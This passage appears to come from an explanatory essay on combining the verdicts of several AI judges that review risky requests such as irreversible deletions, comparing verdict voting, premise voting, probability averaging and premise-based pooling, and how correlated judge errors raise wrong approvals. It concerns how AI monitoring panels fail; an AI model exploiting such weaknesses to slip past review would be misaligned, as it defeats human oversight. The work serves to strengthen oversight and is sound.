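The combined design has as few wrong approvals as verdict voting and as few wrong blocks as premise voting, but it requires reviewing about one request in 26. Most mistakes remain because the two methods usually err on the same requests. For irreversible actions, the team could also review every approval in which any judge rejected a premise. If judges err independently, this reduces wrong approvals to 0.2% but takes almost five times as many reviews. If the judges copy one another's errors as often as in the earlier model based on MNLI, wrong approvals rise to 3.6%, because the judges are often unanimously wrong.

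### Judges who report probabilities

A judge who is 55% sure that a backup exists and one who is 99% sure both answer "yes", but asking for probabilities preserves the difference. A commenter on *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* called this the obvious solution, but added that the average of several products usually differs from the product of the averages. Suppose the three judges report the following probabilities, and each considers the two premises independent, so each multiplies their probabilities to get the chance that both are true.

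| | p | q | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Judge B | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Judge C | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Average | 67% | 67% | 39% |

Averaging the last column gives a 39% chance that the request is good. Averaging each premise and then multiplying gives 44%. The choice of method matters only if the team's threshold for approval lies between these two figures. An irreversible deletion would need a much higher probability than either.

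Unlike the yes/no votes, these averages don't contradict one another. Two premises can each have a 67% chance of being true while the chance that both are true is 39%. But the panel would then have to treat authorisation as evidence against a backup. If it learned that the user had authorised the request, its probability for a backup would fall from 67% to 58.5%, even though every judge thinks the two questions are unrelated.

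*Premise-based pooling*, which Dietrich and List set out in 2017, avoids this by combining the judges' probabilities for the basic questions first and deriving the rest from them. In the example it gives 44%, but only because the panel also adopts the judges' view that p and q are independent. Without that assumption, if each premise has a 67% chance of being true, the chance that both are true can be anything from 33% to 67%.

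In practice p and q may well be related. Authorised requests might go through a process that makes a backup automatically, while unauthorised ones skip it. The team should then ask each judge how likely it is that the user authorised the deletion, and how likely it is that the company can undo it if the user did authorise it. Suppose the panel's averages are 67% for authorisation and 80% for a backup given authorisation. The chance of both is then 53%. If the chance of a backup without authorisation is 40%, the overall chance of a backup is 67%. Had the team asked about p and q separately and multiplied the averages, it would have calculated 44% for the chance of both.

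Averaging also wastes information when judges have seen different evidence. The same forum discussion gives the example of two people who each see only one of two coins land and want to know whether both came up heads. If both did, each person is sure of one coin and gives the other a 50% chance of heads, so each reports 50% for two heads, and the average is also 50%. Averaging their probabilities for each coin first gives 75% per coin, and multiplying those gives about 56% for both. If they told each other what they saw, they would be certain.

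Kostka and Chudziak, in *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization* (2026), propose a way to tell this kind of disagreement from the kind that discussion can reduce. Their method records which possibilities each model can tell apart, given its tools and data, and moves that model's probabilities towards the group's only as far as those limits allow. In one invented scenario, a model with outdated knowledge came very close to the best estimate it could represent, but remained about a thousand times farther from the group's full estimate. They worked through two invented scenarios with made-up starting beliefs, so the method still needs a test on real judges. If it works, a persistent gap on q would suggest that a judge lacks access to the backup records, which the team should then provide.
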